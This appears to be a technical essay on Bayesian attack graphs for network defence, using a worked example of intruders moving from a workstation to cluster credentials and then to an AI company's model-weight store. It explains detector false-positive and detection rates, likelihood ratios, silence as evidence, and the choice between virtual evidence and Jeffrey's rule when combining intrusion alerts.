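# Updating the probability of network compromise from unreliable intrusion alerts

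## Attack graphs, detector errors and the example network

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer network, or one machine on it, and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Each alert concerns one machine or one stretch of traffic, but the people defending the network usually care more about the probability that the intruder already has access to the most valuable asset, which may be several machines away. An attack graph is a diagram of the steps an intruder could take through a network and what each step requires, so it can show how an attack at the site of the alert could reach that asset. A Bayesian attack graph adds probabilities to this diagram, so that evidence about one machine can change the estimates for the others.

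In *Using Bayesian Networks for Cyber Security Analysis*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2010) use the example of a web server and a file server. They ask how confident defenders can be that the files on the file server are compromised if they suspect that someone has broken into the web server. They also ask how that confidence should change if a file-integrity monitor, which checks whether files have changed, then reports modified files. A plain attack graph can't answer either question because it shows only that the web server gives access to the file server, not whether anyone has used that access.

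*SoK* (Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers that combine attack graphs with alerts, a rather scattered body of work. The reviewers argue for the combination because detectors flag single anomalies without relating them across machines, and the graph holds those relations. But most of the papers solve one narrow problem (46 of the 73 build attack graphs from alerts, for instance), and most join the graph and detectors once without updating the combination later, although real networks and intruders keep changing.

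### Steps and what they require

*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) builds a small attack graph in stages. It begins with a web server that anyone on the internet can contact. To run their own code on that server, attackers need a network route to it, a web service running on it, and a vulnerability in that service. Each of these three conditions is a node. Arrows run from all three to an attack step, and from that step to its result, control of the server. The paper then adds a database server behind a second firewall that accepts connections only from the web server, so control of the web server becomes a requirement for the next attack.

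Requirements form an AND condition if all of them must hold, and an OR condition if one is enough. In Singhal and Ou's largest example, the staff workstations can also contact the database server, so an attacker can target it from either the web server or the machine of an employee who clicked on a malicious link. In *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021) call a node with no incoming arrows a "leaf". A leaf represents a fact about the network, such as a firewall rule or a known flaw. Programs such as MulVAL derive the graph automatically from the network's configuration and the results of a vulnerability scan, and they find routes that a human analyst could easily overlook.

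Many of these graphs assume monotonicity, meaning that an intruder never loses access once they have gained it. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, call this assumption reasonable in most cases. It avoids the need for a graph in which each node describes the state of the entire network. Such graphs grow so fast that they work only for very small networks. Under monotonicity, "workstation compromised" means that the intruder has taken the workstation at some point, whether or not they are still using it.

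What the graph lacks is degree. In Singhal and Ou's words, attack graphs show "what is possible without any indication of what is likely".

### Putting probabilities on the graph

Liu and Man's remedy, proposed in 2005 in *Network vulnerability assessment using Bayesian networks*, was to model the attack paths as a Bayesian network. This is a graph whose nodes are variables, here true or false, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second variable's probability depends on the first's state. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability that the node is true for every combination of states of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it).

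In the example from Xie and colleagues, an attacker can access the file server's files if three things are true: the attacker controls the web server, the web server may connect to the file server, and the file server shares part of its disk with the web server. These three true-or-false parents have eight possible combinations, so the table has eight rows. The probability of access is 0.8 in the row where all three are true and 0 in the other seven. The table for an AND condition normally has one positive row and zeros everywhere else.

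The usual formula for an OR condition is the noisy-OR. If two routes into a node are both open and succeed independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the attacker fails only when both routes fail, so the node is true with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Once the tables are complete, every node has a prior, which is its probability of compromise before considering any evidence. In *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012) calculate the prior for a server with two flaws. They put the probability of an active remote attacker at 0.7. Such an attacker exploits a flaw in the file-transfer service with probability 0.85 and a flaw in the remote-login service with probability 0.70. Exploiting the file-transfer flaw then gives full control of the server with probability 0.65, while exploiting the remote-login flaw always does. An active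 attacker fails to gain full control only if both the remote-login route (0.30) and the file-transfer route (1 − 0.85 × 0.65, or 0.4475) fail. The probability that both fail is 0.30 × 0.4475, or 0.134, so the attacker succeeds with probability 0.866. Multiplying this by the 0.7 probability of an active attacker gives the server a prior of 0.61.

The same tables also let the administrator reason from effect to cause. If the administrator learns for certain that the server is compromised, the probability that the attacker exploited the remote-login flaw rises from 0.49 to 0.81. Exploiting that flaw always leads to full control, so the new figure is 0.49 divided by 0.606, the earlier probability that the server is compromised. The probability after the evidence is called the posterior.

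The exploit probabilities used as inputs are somewhat suspect. They often come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for rating the severity of software flaws, and researchers largely use their own judgment to convert the ratings into probabilities. Xie and colleagues convert its high, medium and low ratings of attack complexity into success probabilities of 25%, 75% and 85%. Ou co-wrote that paper, but a year later Singhal and Ou use 20%, 60% and 90% for the same ratings. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that the scores estimate a flaw's impact, not its chance of successful exploitation, and that researchers use them because they have nothing better.

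Another problem is that the arrows of a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but two machines on the same office network can often attack each other. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues, 2016) avoids loops by giving every path its own copies of the nodes, so that each copy records where the attacker has already been. This makes the graph grow very quickly, so the model has to cap the number of steps.

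### What could happen and what has happened

*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) gives a small example in which the database server has a 79.9% probability of compromise before any evidence comes in. This figure makes sense for planning, as an estimate of how likely an attacker would be to get as far as the database if one turned up. It would be implausible for most companies as the probability that somebody is in the database right now, since few operators believe the chance is that high.

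Xie and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, between "what could happen" and "what's really happening". Their analogy is an open door, which leads to no burglary until a burglar approaches. For live analysis, they give each important early step an additional parent, the attack action node, which is true only when an attacker is attempting that step. When the node is false, the step has probability zero even if all its other requirements hold. Defenders choose the node's prior and may raise it when they have recently seen attacks of the same type.

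Muñoz-González and colleagues disagree with part of this. They set the probability at the starting node to 1, arguing that attackers always have full rights on their own machines, and they criticise models that use a lower number. They show that with a starting probability of 0.7, discovering that one machine is compromised raises the probability of every other node, including a node on a branch that the attacker shows no sign of having taken, a result they call misleading.

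They have a point about planning, but for the defender's question the general rise looks right. Before the discovery there might have been no attacker, and now there certainly is one, which is a reason to worry somewhat more about every machine that attacker could reach. A calculation that assumes an attacker is present from the start cannot reflect this change.

So a live analysis needs a starting probability below 1. Poolsappasit and colleagues say that the administrator assigns it subjectively. Aguessy and colleagues suggest 0.7 for the internet as a source of attack, 0.4 for servers that face the public and 0.1 for internal database servers. These values seem high for any particular day, since actual intrusions are rare.

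### Detector errors and Bayes' rule

An alert is evidence of compromise but far from proof. Li, Ou and Rajagopalan (2010) give two reasons: false alarms are so numerous that it is hard to know what an alert means, and some attacks set off no detector. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) defines a detector's rate of each kind of error as a conditional probability.

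- The detection rate, t, is the probability of an alert when the event the detector watches for has happened. The false-negative rate is 1 − t.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the probability of an alert when that event has not happened.

The two rates need not add up to 1, because they describe different situations. A detector that raised an alert 90% of the time, whether or not an attack was happening, would have t = 0.9 and f = 0.9, and its alerts would give no information about whether there was an attack.

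A false-positive rate also means little without a unit. Axelsson imagines a site that records 100,000 events a day, with a false alarm on one harmless event in every 100,000. The false-positive rate f is then 0.00001 per event. The site can expect one false alarm a day on average, and if false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is about 63%. That daily probability is more than 60,000 times the per-event probability for the same detector. A comparison of t with f is therefore valid only if both cover the same unit, such as one host for one day.

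The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the node is compromised than if it is not. For an alert, this is t divided by f. Aguessy and colleagues use a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 1% in their test case, so the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.05, or about 20. One of the sensors in Xie and colleagues' model has the same false-positive rate but misses 10% of attacks, ten times as many, which lowers the ratio only to 18. Halving the false-positive rate would have doubled the ratio, which is why f usually affects the meaning of an alert more than t does.

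Bayes' rule then says how far the evidence should move the estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of something with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a workstation has a prior probability of compromise of 0.02 and its detector has t = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the prior odds of compromise are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 1 to 49. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so it raises the odds to 16 to 49. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts these odds to a probability of 16 ÷ 65, or about 0.246.

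Counting cases gives the same answer and may be easier to believe. Out of 10,000 such workstations, 200 are compromised, and 160 of those produce an alert. The other 9,800 are clean, but 490 of them also produce an alert. So 160 of the 650 alerts, or 24.6%, are genuine. In this example, treating the 80% detection rate as the probability of compromise given an alert would overstate that probability by a factor of more than three.

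### The example network

This calculation covers a single machine. The defender's question needs at least a short chain of them, and an invented one with three nodes is enough. Suppose an AI company keeps the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to run it) in a store inside its computing cluster. The nodes are:

- W: the intruder has taken control of a staff workstation.
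- C: the intruder has obtained credentials for the cluster.
- S: the intruder has reached the weight store. "Reached" means having gained read access to it, whether or not the intruder has copied anything out.

The arrows run from W to C and from C to S, and there are no other attack paths. The prior probability of W is P(W) = 0.02. An intruder who has the workstation also has the credentials with probability P(C|W) = 0.3, where the vertical bar means "given". An intruder who has the credentials has also reached the store with probability P(S|C) = 0.4. The probability of C is zero without the workstation, and the probability of S is zero without the credentials, so the table for each of these two nodes has two rows.

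In any Bayesian network, the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each node's table. Three true-or-false nodes would allow eight states, but the chain rules out four of them, such as stolen credentials with no compromised workstation. These four remain:

| State | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compromised | 1 − 0.02 | 0.98 |
| W only | 0.02 × 0.7 | 0.014 |
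| W and C | 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.0036 |
| W, C and S | 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.0024 |

The state probabilities add up to 1. A node's prior is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is true, so C has a prior of 0.006 and S has a prior of 0.0024, or about 1 in 417.

The planning question is how likely an intruder who takes the workstation is to go on to reach the store, and the answer is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. This is fifty times the prior of S. The only difference is that the prior also includes a factor of 0.02, the probability that anyone has taken the workstation. By coincidence, Singhal and Ou also get 0.12 for their web server and database server, from 0.2 × 0.6.

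Each node has its own detector, which enters the graph as a separate sensor node. All the rates are per day:

| Detector on | Detection rate, t | False-positive rate, f | Likelihood ratio of an alert, t ÷ f |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |

The credentials detector is the least sensitive of the three and misses 40% of thefts. But it gives far fewer false alarms than the workstation detector, so its alerts are nearly twice as strong evidence about the node it monitors.

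These numbers are illustrative round figures that keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and none was measured on a real network. The 0.3 matches the default that Aguessy and colleagues use for the chance that an attacker attempts a further step, but they describe that quantity as difficult to estimate and test it from 0 to 100%. The numbers in real models often have little more evidence behind them. According to *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026), analysts typically build Bayesian networks for cyber risk by hand, because automatic methods need large datasets that the field often does not have. Xie and colleagues note that records of real traffic generally do not show which machines an attacker compromised, and that attackers keep adapting, so even a careful estimate may soon be out of date.

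## How a detector is attached to the graph

A detector's error rates can be used only after someone decides what its alerts are evidence of. An alert is a message about a machine, an account or some network traffic, while a node stands for a fact, such as "the intruder has obtained credentials for the cluster". The choice of node matters because the same alert can be a true positive for attempted theft but a false positive for successful theft.

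### Matching an alert to a node

*The IDMEF* (Debar, 2007) describes a standard format for alerts, the Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format. The format has fields for the target machine's address, the port number of the attacked service, and the software flaw's number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known flaws. These fields match the requirements of an attack step in a graph like Singhal and Ou's, so a program can search the graph for the step with the same machine, service and flaw as the alert.

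Many alerts have no CVE number because they concern behaviour, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine. The format also has a field for the account somebody is trying to use, which may be enough for a match. In the example network, an alert about odd use of a cluster account would be matched to C.

Some detection rules are too broad to match a single node. *Cisco Secure Firewall*, a rule for the log-analysis software Splunk, groups several classes of serious firewall alert under one name. Its label lists five techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, including extracting stored credentials and exploiting a public-facing application. Most attack graphs would have separate nodes for those two. The analyst can check the original firewall event, which is usually more specific. If the event is still ambiguous, the sensor node can have both candidates as parents, and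 its table then needs four rows instead of two.

An alert may also match a step whose requirements don't hold, such as an attack on a service that the machine doesn't run. Zhai, Ning and colleagues (2004), in *Reasoning about Complementary Intrusion Evidence*, leave such alerts out of their graph. This removes many false alarms, but a genuine alert can look impossible if the detector missed an earlier attack that met those requirements. They therefore re-examine the rejected alerts when later evidence doesn't fit.

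Once the analyst has chosen the node, the detector's two error rates fill in the table. For the detector on C it looks like this:

| State of C | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials stolen | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Credentials not stolen | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The arrow runs from C to the sensor node because a theft causes alerts. Both rates are per day, so the sensor node is true if at least one alert arrived that day, and a burst of twenty counts once. When an alert arrives, the analyst sets the sensor node to true. This is hard evidence that an alert occurred, but C stays uncertain, and Bayes' rule determines how much its probability changes.

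### Treating an alert as certain

A simpler approach is to omit the sensor node and set C itself to true. Muñoz-González and colleagues do this in their main model for any node where they observe evidence of compromise. They explicitly assume that the intrusion detection system may miss events but raises no false alarms, or that someone has already investigated and discarded any false alarms. They add that such assumptions are common in work on attack graphs.

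For the detector on C, this means changing the false-positive rate from 0.02 to 0. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, so one alert makes the theft certain, however small its prior probability. The probability that the intruder has reached the weight store becomes 0.4, which is the probability that an intruder with the credentials has reached it.

The actual false-positive rate of 2% gives much lower probabilities. Out of 10,000 days, an intruder has the credentials on 60, and 36 of those days bring an alert. The other 9,940 days bring about 199 false alarms. Only 36 in 235 alerts are therefore genuine, so the probability of C is 0.153 and that of S is 0.4 × 0.153, or 0.061. Assuming no false alarms overstates both probabilities by a factor of 6.5. The 2% rate is too high to ignore because it is more than three times the 0.6% prior probability of a theft.

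The clause about investigation makes the assumption easier to defend. If an analyst has confirmed that the credentials were stolen, C should be 1. But a defender probably needs the calculation most before anyone has confirmed anything, for example to decide which alert to investigate first.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also sketch a correction for uncertain alerts. They add the detector's error probability, pₑ, to the node's own table. For an AND condition, if a requirement is missing, the node is true with probability pₑ instead of the original 0. If all the requirements hold, the probability is 1 − (1 − pₑ)(1 − p), where p is the product of the original exploit probabilities.

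Applying this correction to C with pₑ = 0.02 changes the row for a clean workstation from 0 to 0.02, and the row for a compromised one from 0.3 to 0.314. Before any alert, the probability of C is then 0.026, over four times the true prior. If an alert sets C to true, the probability of W becomes 0.243, which is much closer to the 0.165 that a sensor node gives than to the 1 that hard evidence gives without the correction. But the probability of S is still at least 0.4, because the corrected node means "the credentials have been stolen or the detector has made a mistake". The table for S treats both as a theft, although a false alarm can't help an intruder reach the store. With a separate sensor node the error has no path to S, which seems the best reason for having one. Xie et al. and Aguessy et al. both use separate sensor nodes.

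### Attempt, success and state

A sensor node can hang from three different places on an attack path: the attacker's attempt at a step, the success of that step, or the resulting state of the machine. Whether an alert counts as a false positive depends on the place:

| What happened | Attempt | Success | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless activity on a clean machine set off the alert | False | False | False |
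| An attack set off the alert but failed | True | False | False |
| An attack set off the alert and succeeded | True | True | True |
| Harmless activity set off the alert on a machine that an intruder took last week | False | False | True |

Failed attacks are the most troublesome case. The detector correctly reports an attempt, but the machine is not compromised. An analyst measuring the false-positive rate has to decide whether such an alert counts as an error, and two analysts could reasonably publish very different rates for the same detector.

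Any alert on a compromised machine counts as a detection, even if it is correct by luck, as in the last row, because a state node represents only whether the intruder has the machine. An exploit succeeds at one moment, but under monotonicity the machine stays compromised, and a scan a week later may still find the traces.

Detection products make some of these distinctions in their alert classes. Cisco's *Intrusion Event Details* lists separate classes for attempted, unsuccessful and successful user privilege gain. An "unsuccessful" alert should raise the probability of an attempt and lower the probability that it worked, which is impossible if every alert is attached to the same node. An "attempted" alert for administrator access does not prove that the attacker has that access, according to O'Reilly's *Attempted Administrator Privilege Gain*, an entry in a handbook on the intrusion detection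 system Snort.

An attempted attack can be hard for a detector to distinguish from a successful one. In 2001 a contributor to the Snort mailing list complained that Snort had no easy way to tell them apart, giving the example of a request to a web server for cmd.exe, the Windows command program. Snort would have needed extra rules to check whether the server replied with code 200, meaning that the request had worked, or 404, meaning that the server had not found the file.

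For example, suppose the 0.3 chance of a theft from a compromised workstation is the product of a 0.6 chance that the intruder tries to steal the credentials and a 0.5 chance that the attempt works. Suppose also that the detector responds to attempts, whether or not they succeed, with the usual rates of 0.6 and 0.02. The prior probability of an attempt is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. An alert raises it to 0.267. The probability of C rises to half of that, 0.134, and the probability of W rises to 0.273.

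If the analyst attaches this detector to C instead, alerts on failed attempts become false positives, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.02 to 0.0235. After an alert, the probability of C is again 0.134, but the probability of W is only 0.146, about half the correct figure. In the two-row table, false positives are equally common on clean and compromised workstations, whereas failed thefts occur only on compromised ones. A failed theft is therefore strong evidence of an intruder on the workstation, and attaching the detector to C loses most of that evidence.

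Internet-facing servers are a more extreme case, because strangers attack some of them every day. If a detector catches the attempts on 80% of days, whether or not they succeed, its detection rate and false-positive rate for the state "server compromised" are both 0.8. Its alerts then carry no information about compromise, even though it may detect attempts very well.

It is therefore safer to attach the sensor to whatever the detector observes and use the graph to infer the consequences. This requires a node for the attempt, which many attack graphs lack. The example network also lacks one, and its three detectors all report on states.

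### Combining alerts with evidence about the machine

Zhai and colleagues similarly distinguish event-based evidence (observations of attacks) from state-based evidence (observations of their effects). For example, an alert about an exploit is event-based evidence, while a scan that finds a rootkit, a set of tools for hiding an intrusion, is state-based evidence. They link the two kinds through what an attack requires and what it changes, so that each can be used to check the other.

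The paper's example is an attack on sshd, the program that handles remote logins. The attack works only if a vulnerable version of sshd is running. If it succeeds, the attacker gains full control of the machine and sshd stops. When the attack's requirements are met, the alert's node is true with probability 0.6, the share of such alerts that were genuine in the past. Otherwise the probability is 0. If a later scan finds that sshd has stopped, the probability rises to 1, because the tables include no other reason for it to stop. That is probably too strict, since programs also stop for innocent reasons. If sshd had stopped innocently in one in ten of the false-alert cases, the probability would be 0.6 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.94.

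Zhai and colleagues tested the method on three networked computers, with Snort as the detector and five staged attacks. They added recorded background traffic that set off 325 false alerts. In the attack they describe most fully, the victim was a Windows machine with a vulnerable file-transfer server. The probability of the alert about the initial break-in rose from 0.3 to 1, while 169 of the false alerts fell from 0.25 to 0. The other 156 false alerts, all of one type, stayed at 0.075 because none of the state evidence was relevant to them. Before they used the state evidence, the average probability for alerts on successful attacks was 1.5 to 1.8 times the average for all other alerts, and afterwards it was 14 to 28 times that average. The results are encouraging, but the researchers staged the attacks themselves and knew which traces to look for.

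The 156 identical alerts would have given one of the graph's tables 2¹⁵⁶ entries, so they were merged into a single node meaning "at least one of these is a successful attack". Its probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n alerts that are each genuine with probability p. This formula assumes the alerts are independent, but identical false alarms often share a cause. The merged node had a probability of 0.5, even though all 156 alerts were false.

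State evidence can also reveal attacks that the detector missed. If a monitor reports a change that no alert explains, the program adds a hypothetical attack that would explain it. Six of the ten hypotheses in the experiments were successful attacks that Snort had missed, and a seventh was a real attempt that had failed. Zhai and colleagues calculated the probability of each hypothesis on the condition that the attack had taken place, because they saw no way to estimate how likely an attacker was to choose a given attack. Two rival explanations of the same altered web page therefore both got a probability of 1.

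In the model, an alert's node is true only if the attack succeeded, so evidence that an attack failed lowers the probability of the alert, as if nobody had attacked. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the model's use. They also treat reports about the state of the machine as certain when a tool can check it. In the example network, the detector on S raises a false alarm on 1% of days, while the prior probability that an intruder has reached the store is 0.24%, so the detector's reports need a sensor node as much as other alerts do.

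The 0.6 in the sshd example is the share of alerts that are genuine, not a detection rate. Zhai and colleagues point out that this share depends on how often attacks occur as well as on the detector. For the detector on C, the share is 15.3%. If the defenders already know that an intruder has the workstation, the prior of C is 0.3 and the share rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.194, or 92.8%, even though the detector and its error rates are the same. A share measured on one network, or in one month, can therefore be badly wrong for another, while t and f are more likely to carry over.

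### Alerts with a confidence score

Some detectors attach a confidence score to each alert. In Debar's format, the score can be low, medium, high or a number. IANA's *idmef parameters*, the official register of the format's codes, defines the number as a "posterior probability value". IETF's *IDMEFv2* (2026), a draft successor to the format, has a field for a decimal confidence value. Debar warns that different detectors may compute their scores differently, and that these scores often should not be compared.

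A sensor node can include a detector's confidence scores by having one outcome for each score and one for no alert. The analyst estimates from past cases how often each outcome occurs with and without a theft, so the calculation doesn't depend on what the scores are called. Suppose the detector on C gives a high-confidence alert on 40% of days with stolen credentials and 0.4% of days without, and a low-confidence alert on 20% of days with stolen credentials and 1.6% of days without. The total alert probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.02, but the likelihood ratio is now 100 for a high score and 12.5 for a low one. A high score raises the probability of C from 0.006 to 0.376, while a low score raises it only to 0.070.

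A numerical score is more tempting to use directly, for example by setting the probability of C to 0.8 when an alert arrives with a score of 0.8.

### Virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule

There are two standard ways to update a node on uncertain evidence. Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence treats the evidence as a likelihood ratio and applies it to the node's prior probability. Richard Jeffrey's rule treats the evidence as a new posterior probability, which replaces the node's old one. The rest of the graph then adjusts to the new value, while the conditional probabilities of the other nodes given that node stay the same.

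*Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) describes how virtual evidence works in a Bayesian network. The analyst adds a child node to the uncertain variable, gives the child a table with the right likelihood ratio, and sets it to true. A sensor node is a child node of this kind, and it is set to true when an alert arrives. Only the ratio matters, so 0.6 to 0.02 has the same effect as 30 to 1, and many programs accept the ratio directly, without the extra node.

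The two methods give very different results for a score of 0.8, so the update depends on what the score was meant to express. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of C becomes 0.8, and the probability of S, that an intruder has reached the weights, becomes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. As virtual evidence, 0.8 against 0.2 is a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds of C from 6 to 994 to 24 to 994. The probability of C is then 0.024, and the probability of S is 0.0094.

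Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analyse the two methods together, and one can be translated into the other. Peng and colleagues give the formula, which divides each imposed probability by the one it replaces. Here the two quotients are 0.8 ÷ 0.006 and 0.2 ÷ 0.994, which give a likelihood ratio of about 663. An ordinary alert from this detector has a ratio of 30, so anyone who imposes the 0.8 is treating the alert as more than twenty times as strong as an ordinary one.

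Jeffrey's rule requires a probability that already takes everything into account, including how rare thefts are on this network, whereas Pearl's method of virtual evidence requires only the strength of the new evidence. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, cites the phrases "all things considered" and "nothing else considered" for these two kinds of input. Jacobs suggests thinking of Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's method as improving one, but admits that this guidance is vague.

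*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2023) recommends Jeffrey's rule when a source gives a probability distribution for the uncertain variable, and virtual evidence when it gives a likelihood. The numerical score is officially defined as a posterior probability, which, taken literally, would call for Jeffrey's rule.

A posterior depends on a prior, and the prior behind the score is normally the vendor's. If the vendor tuned the detector on data in which half the cases were attacks, the prior odds were 1 to 1, so a score of 0.8 means a likelihood ratio of 4, and the calculation with virtual evidence is correct. If the vendor instead used this network's prior of 0.006, Jeffrey's rule is correct. Vendors could remove the ambiguity by publishing the prior along with the score.

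The scores can also be partly checked without the vendor's help. Munk and colleagues show that Jeffrey's rule is consistent with a model only if the imposed probabilities could have come from the model's own prior by Bayes' rule. The probabilities must therefore average to the prior over all days, including days without an alert. The detector on C raises an alert on about 2.3% of days. If every alert had a score of 0.8, the alerts alone would bring the average to at least 0.019, three times the prior of 0.006, so those scores can't be posteriors for this network.

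Another drawback of Jeffrey's rule is that when alerts come from several detectors, the result depends on the order in which they are applied. Suppose one detector's score sets the probability of C to 0.8 and another's sets the probability of S, that somebody has reached the weights, to 0.1. If the score for C is applied first, S ends at 0.1 and C falls to 0.735. If the score for S is applied first, C ends at 0.8 and S rises to 0.775. Peng and colleagues explain that each newly imposed probability can change the earlier ones, whereas virtual evidence keeps its likelihood ratio whatever else arrives, so the order makes no difference.

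Virtual evidence is therefore the better default for a stream of alerts. Jeffrey's rule suits an analyst who has looked at all the evidence and concludes there is an 80% chance of a theft. That judgment should replace the calculated probability, because multiplying it by the prior would count the rarity of thefts twice. Muñoz-González and colleagues may mean something like this when they allow a node to take "a value corresponding to the evidence observed" instead of 1.

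### Detector reliability in alert correlation

*Handling IDS' Reliability in Alert Correlation* (Tabia and Leray, 2010) applies virtual evidence to real alerts. Alert correlation combines many alerts to work out what an attacker is doing. The paper's model is a Bayesian network that learns from past data which minor alerts tend to come before severe attacks. It attaches detectors in the same way as an attack graph, though it isn't one. Each minor alert has a node Aᵢ for the malicious activity and a child Rᵢ for what Snort reported. Only Rᵢ is observed, and its conditional probability table holds Snort's reliability for that type of alert.

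Tabia and Leray trained the network on one month of Snort alerts from a university campus in the summer of 2007 and tested it on the next month's. It used 27 types of minor alert to predict nine types of severe attack on web services. Adding the reliability nodes reduced the false-alarm rate from 1.58% to 0.74%, or from 29 false alarms a day to 13, but also reduced the share of severe attacks predicted from 76.9% to 73.9%. They had corrected only three types of alert, which made up most of Snort's false alarms.

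A small correction more than halved the false alarms but lowered the prediction rate by three percentage points. The drop was uneven, and for one of the nine attacks, a denial-of-service attack, the rate fell from 56% to 37%. The "severe attacks" in the test were high-severity Snort alerts, so the experiment measures how well the network predicts Snort's later alerts, which may differ from how well it predicts real attacks.

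Tabia and Leray's description of reliability is also a little ambiguous. They define the table entry as the probability of a report given malicious activity, but then explain it as the probability that a report is due to a real attack. The first is the detection rate and the second is the share of alerts that are genuine, which are 60% and 15% for the detector on C. In their experiment, they computed the frequency of each alert with and without an attack, which are the correct values for the table. They couldn't include attacks that Snort had missed, because finding those would have required the original network traffic and they had only the alert logs.

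## How alerts and silence change the probability at each node

With three nodes and three detectors, the example network is small enough to update by hand. The method is to multiply the prior of each of the four possible states by the probability of the day's observations in that state, then divide each product by the sum of all four. This division, called normalising, makes the results add up to 1.

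Suppose the detectors on W and C raise alerts one day while the detector on S stays silent. If nothing is compromised, both alerts are false alarms and the silence is correct, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.99. If the intruder has reached the store, both alerts are genuine and the detector on S has missed the intruder, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1.

| State | Prior | Probability of the observations | Product | Posterior |
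|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing compromised | 0.98 | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | 0.000970 | 32.1% |
| W only | 0.014 | 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.01584 | 0.000222 | 7.3% |
| W and C | 0.0036 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.4752 | 0.001711 | 56.7% |
| W, C and S | 0.0024 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.048 | 0.000115 | 3.8% |

S is true only in the last state, so its posterior probability is 3.8%. C is true in the last two states, which gives 60.5%, and W is true in the last three, which gives about 68%. So the credentials have probably been stolen, but the intruder has probably not reached the weights.

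Multiplying the detectors' probabilities is valid only if, in any given state, an error by one detector doesn't make an error by another more likely. All figures in this section depend on that assumption, and real detectors may well violate it.

The same procedure gives the rest of the possible results. A dash means that the analyst did not consult the detector.

| Detector on W | Detector on C | Detector on S | P(W) | P(C) | P(S) |
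|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.24% |
| Alert | – | – | 24.6% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| – | Alert | – | 16.5% | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| – | – | Alert | 19.2% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| Alert | Alert | – | 76.0% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Silent | Silent | Silent | 0.33% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| Alert | Silent | Silent | 20.3% | 2.0% | 0.13% |
| Silent | Alert | Silent | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.15% |
| Silent | Silent | Alert | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
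| Alert | Alert | Silent | 67.9% | 60.5% | 3.8% |
| Alert | Silent | Alert | 62.9% | 54.4% | 53.5% |
| Silent | Alert | Alert | 58.6% | 58.5% | 57.6% |
| Alert | Alert | Alert | 99.1% | 98.9% | 97.2% |

After an alert on S, the probability that the intruder has reached the weights is 17.8% if the other two detectors are not checked, but only 1.9% if both are silent. An intruder who had reached the weights would have set off at least one of those two with 92% probability, so their silence makes it much more likely that the alert on S is a false alarm.

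If the detector on W alerts and the other two are silent, P(S) falls to 0.13%, about half its prior. The alert makes an intrusion more likely, but the silence further along the path lowers P(S) by more than the alert raises it. A defender who looked only at the alert would wrongly conclude that the danger to the weights had risen.

### Silence as evidence

The likelihood ratio of silence is (1 − t) ÷ (1 − f), the probability of no alert if the node is compromised divided by the probability of no alert if it isn't. For the detector on S this is 0.1 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.10, so a silent day divides the odds that the intruder has reached the store by about ten. The ratio is 0.21 for the detector on W and 0.41 for the one on C, whose silence is weaker evidence because it misses many thefts.

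The detection rate t matters more than the false-positive rate f when a detector is silent, unlike when it raises an alert. Raising t from 0.9 to 0.95 for the detector on S would halve the likelihood ratio of its silence, while halving f would hardly change it.

A silent detector therefore has a different effect from a missing one. After alerts on W and C, the probability of S is 28.2% if the store has no detector and 3.8% if it has a working detector that stays silent. In a Bayesian network program, the analyst sets the sensor node to false if a working detector stayed silent, and leaves it unset if there was no working detector. An unset sensor node doesn't change the other probabilities, because the probabilities of an alert and of silence add to 1 in every state.

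The main danger in mixing up the two cases is treating a failed detector's silence as evidence. If the detector on S crashed overnight and the analyst enters its silence as evidence, the calculation gives 3.8% instead of the correct 28.2%. An intruder who can switch the detector off has a good reason to cause this error.

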